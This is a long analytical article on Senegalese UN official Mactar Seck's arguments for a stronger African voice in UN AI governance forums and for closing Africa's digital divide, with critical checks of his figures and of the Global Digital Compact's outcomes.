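# Mactar Seck on Africa's place in global AI governance

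## Who Mactar Seck is and where he spoke

Mactar Seck is a Senegalese digital policy specialist. Until May 2026 he led technology and innovation work at the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (ECA), the UN's regional body for African economic and social development, based in Addis Ababa. In that post he took part in UN discussions of global AI governance, the attempts by states, companies, researchers and civic groups to agree on international norms and institutions for AI.

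He argued there that Africa needs a stronger voice where states discuss rules for AI, and that the continent must close its gap in access to technology or remain a consumer of what others build. He also argued that AI should serve development, and his examples were mostly farming, health care, schools and the climate. He did not develop these claims into a theory. His public record on AI consists of short speeches, remarks made while chairing conference sessions, and one long interview, so how to interpret his statements depends a good deal on where he was speaking, in what capacity, and how well anyone recorded his words.

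### From telecoms research to the UN

Seck came to AI from telecommunications. In *The ECA is laying the foundations for an African digital economy*, an interview with the journal *Global Africa*, Seck (2024) listed his earlier posts in Senegal: director general of the telecommunications regulator, executive secretary of the High Council for Industry, and head of the teleservices and innovation division at Sonatel, the national telecom operator. He had also been a senior researcher in the France Telecom group, where he earned a European patent on a system for compressing data and images. In 1996 he won the Senegalese president's grand prize for science and innovation. His speaker profile for the African IGF (2025), a regional conference on the internet, gives almost the same list in similar words. Neither account dates the posts, so their order is unclear. Both accounts presumably come from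 Seck himself.

This background probably explains some of his emphases. When he discusses the digital economy, he tends to start with networks, electricity, regulators and private investors, and he has a former regulator's interest in tax. His session at the mobile industry's October 2025 meeting in Kigali was about fiscal policy reform, according to *Mactar Seck* (2025), a speaker page from GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

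ECA credits him with more than two decades of service. He was its focal point, the official through whom it took part, for two long-running UN efforts on digital policy, the World Summit on the Information Society and the Internet Governance Forum. He also coordinated its centre for digital identity, digital trade and the digital economy. His final title was Chief of the Emerging and Frontier Technologies, Innovation and Digital Transformation Section. AI was only one part of that job, sharing an entry with data governance and financial technology in ECA's list of eleven areas of his work.

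In May 2026, ECA held a farewell lecture for Seck on whether Africa is prepared for a technological revolution. ECA's *Mactar's Farewell Lecture Agenda* allots him forty minutes, followed by seven discussants, including Alison Gillwald of the University of Cape Town and Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology. No new post or later public speech of his has come to light.

### What ECA can do, and what the African Union can do

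The UN's Economic and Social Council set up ECA in 1958 as one of five regional commissions. ECA counts 54 member states.

ECA's legal powers are modest. Under its *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (1994), the commission may study economic and technological problems, collect and publish statistics, advise countries that want it, and help to formulate coordinated policies. It may send recommendations directly to governments, but the terms of reference don't oblige governments to follow them, and ECA may not take action on a country without its government's agreement. In practice, ECA does research, gives advice and convenes meetings. One of its stated aims is to advocate Africa's position at the global level, and most of what Seck said about AI governance fits that aim.

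Seck was a UN official, not a national delegate. ECA's staff belong to the UN Secretariat, and the Secretary-General appoints ECA's head. Seck's job let him gather African positions and report them to UN negotiators, but he had no authority to make commitments for any African state.

The African Union (AU) is based in the same city as ECA but is a different kind of body. Its supreme organ is the Assembly, made up of African heads of state and government. Under AU rules, the Assembly determines common policies and must ensure that member states comply with them. Amani Africa's *Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission* (2023) explains that the Assembly decides by consensus or by vote, and the AU Commission, the union's secretariat and executive arm, carries out its decisions. Unlike ECA, the AU has the standing to demand that states comply, though how far they do is a separate question.

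Seck described ECA as, in a sense, a think tank for the AU, and said it had "initiated or strongly supported" many AU policies. He also said ECA had created the Regional Economic Communities, blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa. This overstates ECA's role, since it encouraged regional blocs but states founded them by treaty.

AI offers one case against which to check the broader claim. In July 2024, in Accra, the AU's Executive Council, a body of ministers, adopted a strategy for the whole continent. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas:

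- drawing benefits from AI for African people and firms
- addressing its risks
- building capabilities, from electricity and computing to data and skills
- regional and international cooperation
- public and private investment

One of the fifteen action areas in the African Union (AU) plan is faster African participation in global AI governance, which is close to Seck's first claim. The plan is not a law, but in it the AU calls on member states to write national strategies and asks its Commission for a five-year implementation plan.

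The acknowledgments list Seck and an ECA colleague, Dereje Ashenafi, among more than forty contributors from AU organs, regional blocs, the African Development Bank, UN bodies and elsewhere. AU Commission officials led the work, and the Commission singled out UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for its technical support. ECA therefore supported the policy, but the acknowledgments give no sign that it initiated it. They also don't show which passages Seck influenced, so it would be a mistake to read the strategy as a statement of his views.

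### The UN processes, in order

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) is the oldest of the processes in which Seck worked. Governments met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005 to agree on how digital technology should serve development. Companies and civic groups took part, but governments adopted the final texts, which are political commitments without the force of a treaty. The UN has reviewed progress periodically since then. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, was responsible for the twenty-year review, WSIS+20, in 2025.

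The Tunis summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy roughly as equals. The forum has no decision-making power. Its 2024 session in Riyadh covered topics including innovation, risk, human rights and peace, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. Much of Seck's recorded commentary on AI comes from IGF meetings.

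At the Riyadh meeting he chaired a session on African digital governance, recorded in the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Award Event 78 Digital Governance in Africa-Post-Summit of the Future* (2024). He said there that in 2005 data had not yet become a challenge and nobody at WSIS had to deal with AI, which is a fair short explanation of why newer processes followed.

The first was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. It came with the Pact for the Future, a broader text on development, peace, technology, young people and the reform of global institutions. Governments negotiated the Compact after hearing from companies, researchers and civic groups, and it is a political commitment that is not legally binding. Its five objectives are to close digital divides, widen inclusion in the digital economy, foster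 an open and safe digital space that respects human rights, advance responsible data governance, and strengthen the international governance of AI.

In Riyadh, Seck shortened these objectives to connectivity, inclusion, cybersecurity, data governance and AI. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #5 Bridging digital divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025), a summary of a session at the following year's IGF, uses the same headings. They are convenient, but they change the emphasis. "Cybersecurity" leaves out the human rights half of the third objective. The change to the fifth matters more. In the Compact, it concerns how states govern AI together, but Seck began with what AI could do for agriculture, the climate, education and health, and only then turned to ethics and regulation. His reading of the agreement already reflects his third claim, that AI should serve development.

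The Compact led to two bodies that deal only with AI. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General had convened an advisory group on AI, which found that countries of the Global South had little part in existing efforts at cooperation. *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, an analysis by the African digital policy institute Research ICT Africa, describes the group's proposal for a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a recurring dialogue to make use of it. The General Assembly established both by resolution in August 2025.

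The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has about 40 expert members, who report on the state of the evidence and leave policy to governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance receives their report. It is open to all UN member states, UN agencies, and accredited companies, universities and civic groups. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* adds that nobody may attend in a purely personal capacity. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights.

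The Dialogue makes no binding decisions. Research ICT Africa says the Dialogue's influence comes from setting the agenda and developing norms that states accept voluntarily. Roughly the same is true of everything on this list since 2003. None of these bodies offers a vote on enforceable rules for AI companies, so when Seck asks for a stronger African voice in them, he is asking for influence over agendas and wording.

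Seck co-moderated the African consultation for the Dialogue earlier in 2026, according to ECA's *Regional Dialogue on AI Governance in Africa* (2026). He gave his farewell lecture two months before delegates met in Geneva.

### How good the record is

Seck was a serving UN official when he said nearly everything quoted from him on AI, so it is often hard to separate his own views from those of his office. In the *Global Africa* interview, he answers a question about projects with what "the ECA advocates" and one about sovereignty with what he himself is confident of. A short foreword he signed for ECA, one of the few written texts under his name, is also about the institution, which "stands poised to be a catalyst for change". He may well have believed all of it, but the positions he stated for ECA are primarily evidence of ECA's line and only secondarily of his own thinking.

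The interview is the most reliable source. An academic journal published it in December 2024. The interviewers, the jurist Ibrahima Kane and the political scientist Mame-Penda Ba, pressed Seck at least once, asking how states that cannot build their own digital infrastructure could claim sovereignty over it. But rather little of the interview is about AI.

The conference records contain more about AI but are less reliable. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) posts its captions "as an aid" and warns readers not to treat them as an authoritative record. When Seck gives the size of Africa's digital economy in the Riyadh session, the captions read "80 bill5ion, photography point something percent" of GDP. The figure can be recovered from the next speaker, who puts it at about $180 billion, or 5.2%. Another error can't be resolved this way. Just as Seck turns from the uses of AI to its problems,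 the captions have him saying that "we need to cover with AI". He may have said "govern" or "be careful", which mean different things. The captions of the IGF's *Open Forum 5 Bridging Digital Divide for Inclusive Growth Under the GDC* (2025) have inaudible gaps, and because Seck was moderating, much of what survives is thanks and handovers.

Digital Watch's session summary *UNECA Role in the Internet Ecosystem in Africa* (2023) carries a notice that software generated it from transcripts and recordings, with no guarantee of accuracy. Seck appears as "Dr. Maktar Sek" in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #43 African Union Open Forum Advancing Digital Governance and Transformation* (2025). In its *Open Forum #8 African Union Open Forum 2024* (2024), the ECA speaker is "Dr. Makhtar Sheikh", almost certainly the same man. A search for the usual spelling will miss both.

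Journalists have made errors too. *Electricity, Infrastructure, and Inclusion* (Benamara, 2025), a write-up of an interview at a technology fair, quotes Seck as saying that "around 500 billion people" lack legal identification. The captions from Riyadh have 500 million, which is clearly what he meant. Such records are reliable enough to show which subjects he raised and broadly where he stood, but they cannot support an argument that depends on a single verb or number unless he said the same thing elsewhere.

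The warnings about the "digital colonization" of Africa that are often wrongly attributed to Seck come from Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, another Senegalese expert, who sat on the Secretary-General's advisory group on AI. Seck's language in the *Global Africa* interview is milder. He says Africa has yet to achieve digital sovereignty and should move from consuming technology to producing it.

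## The case for an African voice in UN decisions on AI

Seck never set out his case for an African voice at length, but his remarks contain enough to reconstruct it. People who write international rules think of the problems they know, so if Africans are absent when states draft rules for AI, the rules will tend to omit the problems that matter most to Africans. Most African delegations are small, so their governments should agree on one position before going to the UN. In May 2024 Seck told a meeting of data experts that ECA was working towards "one framework focused on Africa", according to ECA's *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Data Deep Dive concluded* (2024). A year later, he asked at an IGF session how Africa should "amplify its voice at the international level", according to Digital Watch's transcript.

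Seck's claim about missing priorities is plausible, but other people's examples support it better than his own. At an ECA meeting in 2023, the Congolese minister Léon Juste Ibombo asked for AI training data in more languages than English and Chinese. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, sent in before the Geneva Dialogue, raises wages and working conditions, child labour in the mines that supply minerals for AI systems, and a fair share for Africans of the value made from their data. Negotiators from countries that mostly buy the minerals and data would probably not start with these subjects, though they might get to them eventually.

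Africa's share of the UN's membership also supports Seck's case. Its 54 states make up more than a quarter of the members, and a position they all held would be hard to ignore in the General Assembly.

It is less certain that Africa's 54 governments have a common position to bring to the UN. The AU's Malabo Convention, a 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, needed 15 ratifications and came into force only in 2023. By June 2025, 17 countries had ratified it, according to the AU official who chaired the session that Digital Watch transcribed (Seck, in the same session, said 14). If governments are this slow to adopt rules that Africans wrote for Africa, they may not be able to agree on much to say about AI.

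### Fourteen months of consultations

ECA began its work on the Global Digital Compact with a meeting of experts from 32 countries in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July 2023. The UN's resident coordinator in South Africa, Nelson Muffuh, urged them to negotiate "from a position of strength, rather than disadvantage". In ECA's *Stakeholders provide inputs to the UN Global Digital Compact* (2023), Seck promised further consultations to consolidate African voices.

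The result was ECA's *Draft policy declaration on the African contribution to the global digital compact* (2023), which it submitted to the UN's technology envoy. On AI, the participants wanted rules on transparency and liability, and redress for people harmed by automated decisions. They also wanted African economies to take a larger part in global negotiations, including those on taxing platforms that earn money in countries where they have no office.

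The annex to the declaration names sixty participants. It lists twenty-three under South Africa and none under Nigeria or Egypt. The list is probably incomplete, since ECA later put attendance at more than seventy. Most of the government participants were advisers and department heads from telecoms ministries. They could say what specialists thought Africa needed, but they had no mandate to negotiate for their states.

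The UN released the zero draft, its first full text of the Compact, in April 2024. On 7 May ECA and Research ICT Africa discussed it at an online meeting that drew more than 100 registrations. ECA's *ECA and Research ICT Africa (RIA) hosted Regional Open Consultation* (2024) records Seck's most specific request, which was for the Compact to recognise national and regional IGFs, the local counterparts of the global forum, and make it easier for Africans to take part through them. At the same meeting Moses Bayingana presented a draft African Digital Compact that the AU Commission was preparing for adoption in July. Two African texts, ECA's and the AU's, were therefore circulating a few months before the summit, which was awkward for a strategy of speaking with one voice. Participants asked for the two efforts to be aligned and for governments to receive guidance on how to negotiate.

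The next day, more than 40 experts on data and internet policy met in Addis Ababa. The two ambassadors in charge of the UN negotiations, Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, chaired the session, and Seck presented the previous day's messages to them.

A separate review with African companies came late. ECA's *Africa's Private Sector Review of the Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 29 July, less than two months before the summit, and covers a revision from 15 May. The companies asked for a focus on national implementation, evidence of what infrastructure investors would gain, and the use of existing forums instead of new bureaucracy. The review quotes Seck on cyber threats, which he said could cost up to 10% of GDP.

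African diplomats could also influence the text more directly. Rwanda co-facilitated the negotiations with Sweden before Zambia took over, and Namibia co-facilitated the Summit of the Future as a whole. Namibia's minister later said her country had been responsible for representing the interests of the Global South, and of Africa in particular. It is therefore hard to tell whether any African priority in the final text is there because of Seck's consultations, or whether the ambassadors would have included it anyway.

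### What survived in the Compact

In Riyadh in December 2024, Seck said of Africa's priorities, "We can't say all have been captured", but he thought the more important ones had been. The quote comes from the captions of the IGF's *Award Event 78 Digital Governance in Africa-Post-Summit of the Future* (2024), which are clear on this point. Seck was judging the outcome of a process his own section had worked on for over a year, so it makes sense to compare Africa's requests with the text that states adopted.

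Seck's own request was largely successful. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states commit to build on the IGF "and its national and regional initiatives". They also recognise the role of the UN's regional commissions, including ECA, in supporting digital transformation, though neither promise requires much of governments.

The request on prices did worse, as negotiators took it out after the first draft. In Cape Town the participants had proposed an international target under which one gigabyte of mobile data would cost at most 2% of average monthly income. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* included a similar but stricter target of entry-level broadband for less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% of each population. In the adopted Compact, states aim only for costs "accessible to the widest section of the population", and a minimum speed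 of 10 megabits per second is also gone. ECA can't take much credit for the 2% figure, since the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, had already proposed targets of this kind.

The Cape Town participants also wanted a global infrastructure innovation fund, and digital taxes or "other solidarity mechanisms" to pay for shared digital goods. The Compact includes neither the fund nor the taxes. In it, states promise instead to develop "innovative and blended financing mechanisms" for connectivity. They also asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, taking into account an earlier recommendation for a global fund. In his report on those options, published in July 2025, the Secretary-General concedes that despite many announcements progress "remains uneven and is not guaranteed".

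The Compact calls for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" in AI governance and for a Scientific Panel with "balanced geographic representation", but it doesn't set a number of seats for Africa or any other region. The panel's members are also independent experts, so an African member has no duty to argue for positions African governments have agreed on.

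Seck's verdict is about right if by a priority he meant a subject, because connectivity, skills, data and AI capacity are all in the Compact, but it is too generous if he meant a price target or a sum of money. The Namibian minister, who spoke minutes after him, was blunter, saying that without a costed implementation plan "it's all talk". She gave the example of each country setting aside $2 million in the first year and the same in the second. Seck told her she was fully right.

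### From Cotonou to Geneva

In May 2025 ECA used the same method for WSIS+20. African representatives met in Cotonou, Benin, and adopted a declaration that called for a unified African voice in building an inclusive digital future, according to allAfrica's *Why Digital Sovereignty Matters for Africa*. Seck said almost every African country sent people from government, business and civil society. He listed the priorities from Cotonou and the African IGF, held in Dar es Salaam the same month: harmonised policy, narrower digital divides, digital literacy and cooperation between African countries. These are mostly jobs for African governments, and few are requests to UN negotiators.

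When the Tanzanian host summarised the Dar es Salaam forum's declaration for the global IGF in June, he seems to have listed the lack of a defined African common position on digital governance among the continent's problems. The machine-made transcript is rough at that point, but if this reading is correct, the participants thought the position Seck had been trying to build since 2023 did not yet exist.

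The consultation that dealt most directly with AI governance took place in Addis Ababa in April 2026, as part of an African forum on science and technology. Seck moderated it with Federica Falomi of the UN Technology Bank, which supports the least developed countries. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, the co-chairs of the coming Global Dialogue in Geneva, spoke at the opening by video link. The panellists included an Egyptian official, a South African who teaches girls to code, a Tunisian company head and a development banker. The meeting had a declaration on AI governance, which Mandry Ntshani, a South African official, was scheduled to present.

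ECA's aims for the meeting included closing gaps in capacity, protecting human rights and digital sovereignty, promoting open-source software and open AI models, and making different regions' rules compatible. These aims show what ECA hoped to take to Geneva, but they are weaker evidence of what Africans wanted than a list of demands agreed by participants would be.

Much of what ECA had raised came up at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) lists AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation among the recurring themes. The co-chairs stressed that countries need the means to develop and govern AI as well as access to it, and noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue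 on AI Governance* lists persistent divides among the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. Digital sovereignty, which ECA had placed alongside human rights, is not among the themes CADE lists.

But this overlap is weak evidence of African influence. ECA wanted the Addis Ababa meeting to examine the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical sides of AI, and the co-chairs' summary lists the same six in the same order. Both texts presumably drew on earlier UN wording, and ECA had attached the Dialogue's draft themes to the consultation documents. So at least some of the agenda went from New York to Addis Ababa before it reached Geneva. Other developing regions also wanted help with capacity, and the co-chairs could have written the same summary without an African consultation.

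Turnout in Geneva was high, though the published figures differ. CADE reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. One may have counted registrations and the other arrivals, but neither explains its method. Neither figure separates out African delegations, and attendance is a poor measure of influence.

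### Forums without power

The main objection to Seck's approach is that he sought influence where there was little to be had. The Compact and the Dialogue are not binding, so companies still decide what to build and whom to sell it to, and a few governments decide what those companies may do. Research ICT Africa, which favours African engagement with the UN and had co-hosted one of Seck's consultations, describes a vacuum filled by national policies, corporate self-governance and "exclusive multilateral clubs". On this view, even a unanimous, well-drafted African position could change nothing that matters.

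Defenders of the UN route reply that a forum can influence decisions it has no power to make. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026) notes that the Dialogue was the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. Every African state could attend by right, whereas in smaller groups African states depend on the host for an invitation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that France brought Kenya and Egypt into one summit's discussions as partner countries. This helped those two countries but not the other 52 in Africa. Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026) adds that Africans can use the Dialogue to frame the questions themselves instead of responding to others' agendas.

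The Scientific Panel and the Dialogue are examples of agenda-setting, since both began as an advisory group's proposal. However, the same route has not yet produced the money that the Cape Town participants asked for, or an enforceable duty on any AI company.

Even sympathetic groups attach conditions to their support. In Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), six organisations, including the Media Foundation for West Africa and Paradigm Initiative, argued that the Dialogue could create political momentum at the highest level, but only if participants talked to each other instead of giving speeches. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, wanted financing and measurable progress, as it wrote in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for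 Africa*, conclude that global governance is not enough on its own and that African states need stronger regional and national responses. This seems right, since a government can tax or regulate a foreign company in its own market without waiting for the UN.

Seck openly acknowledged the weakness of these forums. At the IGF in June 2025, Anriette Esterhuysen, who helps to run the African School on Internet Governance, complained that every African IGF produced excellent recommendations but nobody checked whether they had been carried out. According to the transcript, Seck replied that the IGF is "just a platform for discussion", with no obligation to implement anything, and that after 19 years of talk "nothing has happened about the recommendation". Digital Watch's summary quotes a tidier, less blunt version of his answer, which he doesn't seem to have spoken in that form. He wanted the IGF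 to produce resolutions, and warned against confusing them with declarations, which he called "just commitment".

By that standard, the Cotonou declaration was also just a commitment. A resolution would also have solved less than he hoped. The General Assembly adopted the Compact itself as an annex to a resolution, which gave UN officials tasks and deadlines but did not oblige any government to pay for a network or any company to change a model.

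Taking part also strains resources, most of all in the smallest states. Seck's colleague Sorene Assefa reported in Riyadh that Africans ECA had consulted said the continent lacked the resources to take part in so many processes. In May 2024, Seck had asked for WSIS, the IGF and the Compact to be aligned. The number of processes has grown since then, partly because of the Compact. African officials met in Addis Ababa on 1 and 2 July 2026 to plan how to carry out WSIS+20 and the Compact, according to ECA's *Operationalizing Africa's WSIS+20 Agenda* (2026). Four days later, the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, where the WSIS Forum and the AI for Good summit were held the same week.

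A ministry with two or three people working on digital policy can't follow all of that. But if African governments have agreed on a position beforehand, a country that can send someone to Geneva can raise the concerns of one that can't. This may be the best practical argument for Seck's method, better than the hope of persuading the large powers.

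## The AI divide and how Seck would close it

Most of what Seck wanted for Africa was beyond the power of UN negotiators because it depended on power stations, phone prices, taxes and schools, which are largely the responsibility of African governments. These factors account for much of what officials now call the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to use, build and govern AI. Seck usually spoke of a digital divide and treated AI as the newest technology Africans risked missing out on.

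Seck told Benamara in April 2025 that "everything starts with electricity", because AI and data centres are impossible without a reliable supply. People also need a network, a connection they can afford, a legal identity, and the skills to use what they find online. Even then, he thinks, Africans will go on consuming what others build unless they do their own research and keep control of their own data.

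ECA had some statistical support for the early steps of this argument. In Riyadh in December 2024, one of its researchers presented a study of 15 African countries over 23 years. She compared the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards, with an index of each country's communications systems, controlling for investment, trade, energy and the quality of institutions. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, better communications was associated with higher development, and energy and institutions also mattered. Her method removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, but it can't show whether networks raised living standards or rising living standards paid for networks.

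### Checking his figures

Seck repeated a handful of numbers from one event to the next.

| What he counted | His figure | When he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Africans online | 37% at the end of 2023, 38% at the end of 2024 | June 2025 |
| Rural Africans online | 25%, 28%, then 23% | December 2024 (twice), April 2025 |
| Gap between men and women online | 10 points in 2023, 13 in 2024 | December 2024 |
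| Africans without electricity | 700 million | June 2025 |
| Africans without legal identity | 500 million | December 2024, June 2025 |
| Africa's share of global platforms | 0.1% | December 2024 |
| Africa's share of technology research | under 1% | December 2024 |

The 38% comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), according to Nairametrics' *Only 38% of Africa's population used internet in 2024*. Seck called the one-point rise "not acceptable". At one point a year, access would reach 44% in 2030, leaving more than half the continent offline. Seck was confident that Africa could claim digital sovereignty, meaning control over its own data, infrastructure and digital rules, by that year.

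One year is a poor basis for a forecast, though. In the *Global Africa* interview, Seck also said that 2.6% of Africans were online in 2000. That makes the average gain since then almost 1.5 points a year. At that rate, about 47% would be online by 2030.

The newest data suggest that the pace has picked up, but ITU revises its past estimates with every edition, so figures from different editions aren't comparable. ITU (2026) estimates that 76% of the world's population is online, but only 32% in low-income countries. For Africa the figure is 42%, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Четверть человечества до сих пор живёт без интернета* (2026). The article relies on the Daily Mail, but its other figures match ITU's own. Going from Seck's 38% to 42% in two years would mean two points a year and 50% by 2030. However, The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion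 global online population* reports that ITU's 2025 edition put Africa at 36%, which is lower than Seck's figure for the year before. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures is therefore not evidence of a six-point jump.

Revisions may also explain the growth in the gender gap. If the gap grew from 10 points to 13 while overall access rose from 37% to 38%, and women are half the population, then the share of women online fell from 32% to 31.5% while the share of men rose from 42% to 44.5%. This is possible, but it would be odd for women to leave the internet in a year when men were joining it quickly. It seems more likely that Seck compared figures from two editions. The gap is still real, and wider than the five-point gap that ITU now reports worldwide.

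Seck gave no source for the numbers of people without electricity or identity, and did not say whether his 0.1% figure for platforms refers to companies, users or market value. These figures are good enough to give a sense of scale.

Seck's figure for cybercrime is almost certainly wrong, perhaps by a large factor. In the interview he said that cybercrime "represents 10% of Africa's GDP", again without a source. The mobile industry contributed $240 billion to Africa's economy in 2025, or 7.8% of GDP, according to GSMA figures in allAfrica's *Only 9 Percent of Africans Now Remain Outside Internet Coverage* (2026). That implies a GDP of about $3.1 trillion, so cybercrime would cost more than $300 billion a year. That is more than the mobile industry contributes and far more than Seck's own figure of $180 billion for the whole digital economy.

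### Networks without users

In 2014 about half of Africans outside the Mediterranean countries lived in areas without mobile broadband coverage. Today only 8% or 9% of people on the whole continent do. But just 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to the GSMA findings in allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). ITU reports a higher share, presumably because it also counts people who go online in other ways. GSMA blames the price of devices, weak digital skills and a lack of local content. Its members sell mobile service and would gain from lower taxes on it, but ITU's data also suggest that price is a barrier. In the least developed countries, most of which are African, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, three times the international target.

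These numbers complicate Seck's starting point. Nine per cent of roughly 1.5 billion people is about 140 million. If 700 million people have no electricity, more than 500 million of them must live within range of a signal. Electricity at home isn't a strict precondition for getting online, since people can charge a phone elsewhere, but a data centre certainly can't run without power.

Seck knew about the usage gap. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he told the IGF in June 2025 that "you have the network but you don't have connectivity" because people couldn't afford the data or the device. His remedies are mostly about price and markets, and they fit this explanation better than his slogan about electricity does.

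### What he proposed

The most concrete remedy is an online tax calculator that ECA built with data on payroll tax, VAT and other taxes on the technology sector in 54 countries. Officials can try different rates until they reach the revenue they need. The idea behind it is that high taxes on phones and data keep people offline. If a government lowers them, more people connect, they trade and work more, and the treasury recovers the money from the rest of the economy. Seck said ECA's research showed gains in broadband access, jobs and total tax revenue.

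But he gave no results for any particular country, and the effect of a tax cut depends on how many people a lower price brings online. A tax cut on data won't help someone who can't afford a phone. The treasury also loses the money immediately and recovers it later, if at all, which may be why finance ministers need persuading. Seck didn't oppose taxing the digital economy in general, and said in the interview that ECA was also studying how digital taxation could raise more revenue.

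Another remedy is a single digital market. Africa has around 130 digital payment systems, and Seck said that more than 100 of them can't exchange payments with the others. A company that builds an app in Senegal may face a different payment system and different data rules in each country it enters. With common rules, it could build the app once and sell it across the continent, and investors who would ignore one small market might pay for a network or data centre that serves many. The legal framework is the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to lower barriers to trade. A shared system for payments between African currencies cuts transaction costs by almost half, according to ECA's deputy executive secretary, Keita (2026), in *CoM 2026, Committee of Experts*. But common rules only matter if governments adopt them, and few have ratified the Malabo Convention.

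Seck wanted private companies to build most of the infrastructure, with governments setting clear rules. This works least well in the countryside, where customers are few and poor, so private investment needs the most public help there. For rural areas, he suggested satellites or Wi-Fi instead of 5G, along with universal access funds, which are public money meant to extend service to neglected areas. He admitted that some of these funds never reach rural people, which he called "a political issue". When he asked the Nigerian businessman Jimson Olufuye in Riyadh how companies could do more, Olufuye asked for subsidies from the same funds.

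Digital identity and training are meant to help people who would still be left out if connections were cheaper. Seck's main example of digital identity is Ethiopia, where ECA has supported the national programme since 2019 by paying for consultants and for software that checks the quality of biometric records. Seck said in 2025 that more than 10 million people had registered. ECA reports that its coding camps for girls have had over 35,000 participants since 2020, and it helped open an AI research centre in Brazzaville in 2022. These projects are useful but very small for a continent of this size.

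Seck's most AI-specific remedy is a catalogue of African AI innovations. He complained that someone in Rwanda couldn't find out what AI developers were doing in Kenya or Senegal. ECA's staff found around 2,400 innovations, selected 343 across about 28 sectors for their impact, and listed them on a website with contact details so that people could learn from each other or work together. This can help people avoid duplicating work, but it doesn't provide computers. Seck did not explain how ECA measured impact. He also didn't say how many of the 343 run on foreign models or servers, which matters a good deal if the aim is for Africans to produce AI and not only apply it.

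### Data centres and who pays for them

ECA's *Economic Report on Africa 2026*, published in April 2026, shortly before Seck left, gives computing more attention. The executive summary starts from productivity. It argues that Africa has grown by adding workers and capital, while productivity has made a negative contribution, and calls for using data and new technologies to reverse this.

Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centres, and companies and governments store most African data abroad. ECA objects to the cost, the delay and the risk to medical, financial and security records. The 1% figure is unreliable. ECA's *Draft ministerial statement* (2026), written for finance ministers meeting in Tangier, cites a post on the blogging site Medium for it. Keita spoke of a share of data centres, but Bafana's *UNECA Warns Africa Risks Remaining Uncompetitive, Urges AI Adoption* gives it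 as a share of capacity. The difference matters for AI because a count gives a small server room the same weight as an enormous computing campus. Africa's share is clearly tiny on either measure.

The draft proposes that neighbouring countries invest jointly in regional data centres and high-performance computing, because a separate system for each state costs too much. Seck had similarly argued for pooling electricity, pointing to Nigeria's supply to its neighbours. Under the draft, data centres would sign long-term contracts with renewable power producers to avoid straining national grids. This partly reverses Seck's sequence, in which power comes first, because a long-term commitment to buy electricity gives investors a reason to build the power plant.

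ECA suggests paying for this through borrowing, better tax collection, pension and sovereign wealth funds, and blended finance, according to allAfrica's *Africa Risks Missing AI Revolution As UN Urges Borrowing*. In blended finance, public money takes on some of the risk to attract private lenders. The draft statement contains no budget, but it invites governments to honour their commitment to spend 1% of GDP on research by 2030, citing an African Union strategy from 2014.

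Namibia's minister had already raised the objection to this kind of document with Seck in Riyadh. He agreed with her that budgets were needed, and added that the continent had "a lot of strategies, a lot of frameworks". If all 54 states set aside the $2 million a year she gave as an example, the total would be $108 million a year, which might pay for planning and advice but not for networks or data centres.

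Six months later he sounded less worried about money. Tobias Thiel of GIZ, the German development agency that was funding some of ECA's work, asked how African governments and companies would pay for so many initiatives now that donors were cutting aid. Seck replied that member states did not have much of a funding problem and that some wanted advice instead of money. He thought the aid freeze came "at the right time" because it would force organisations to work together. This is hard to reconcile with what he had said in Riyadh. The African Union official chairing the session was franker, calling funding a huge challenge and admitting that too few countries had adopted a proposed levy for development.

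Another participant pointed out that the African Union Commission, ECA, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance were all helping governments with data policy, each in its own way. These organisations were trying to harmonise rules, but their different approaches could leave neighbouring countries with incompatible ones. ECA was then helping the Democratic Republic of Congo, Burundi, Tanzania and Mozambique with data governance. Seck said that this work followed the African Union's framework, and if so it should reduce the problem. He had just said that several UN agencies sometimes duplicated each other's work and that the UN now planned to merge those agencies. He seems to have accepted most of the criticism, but merging UN agencies would not address overlaps with organisations outside the UN.

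### Online, but still a customer

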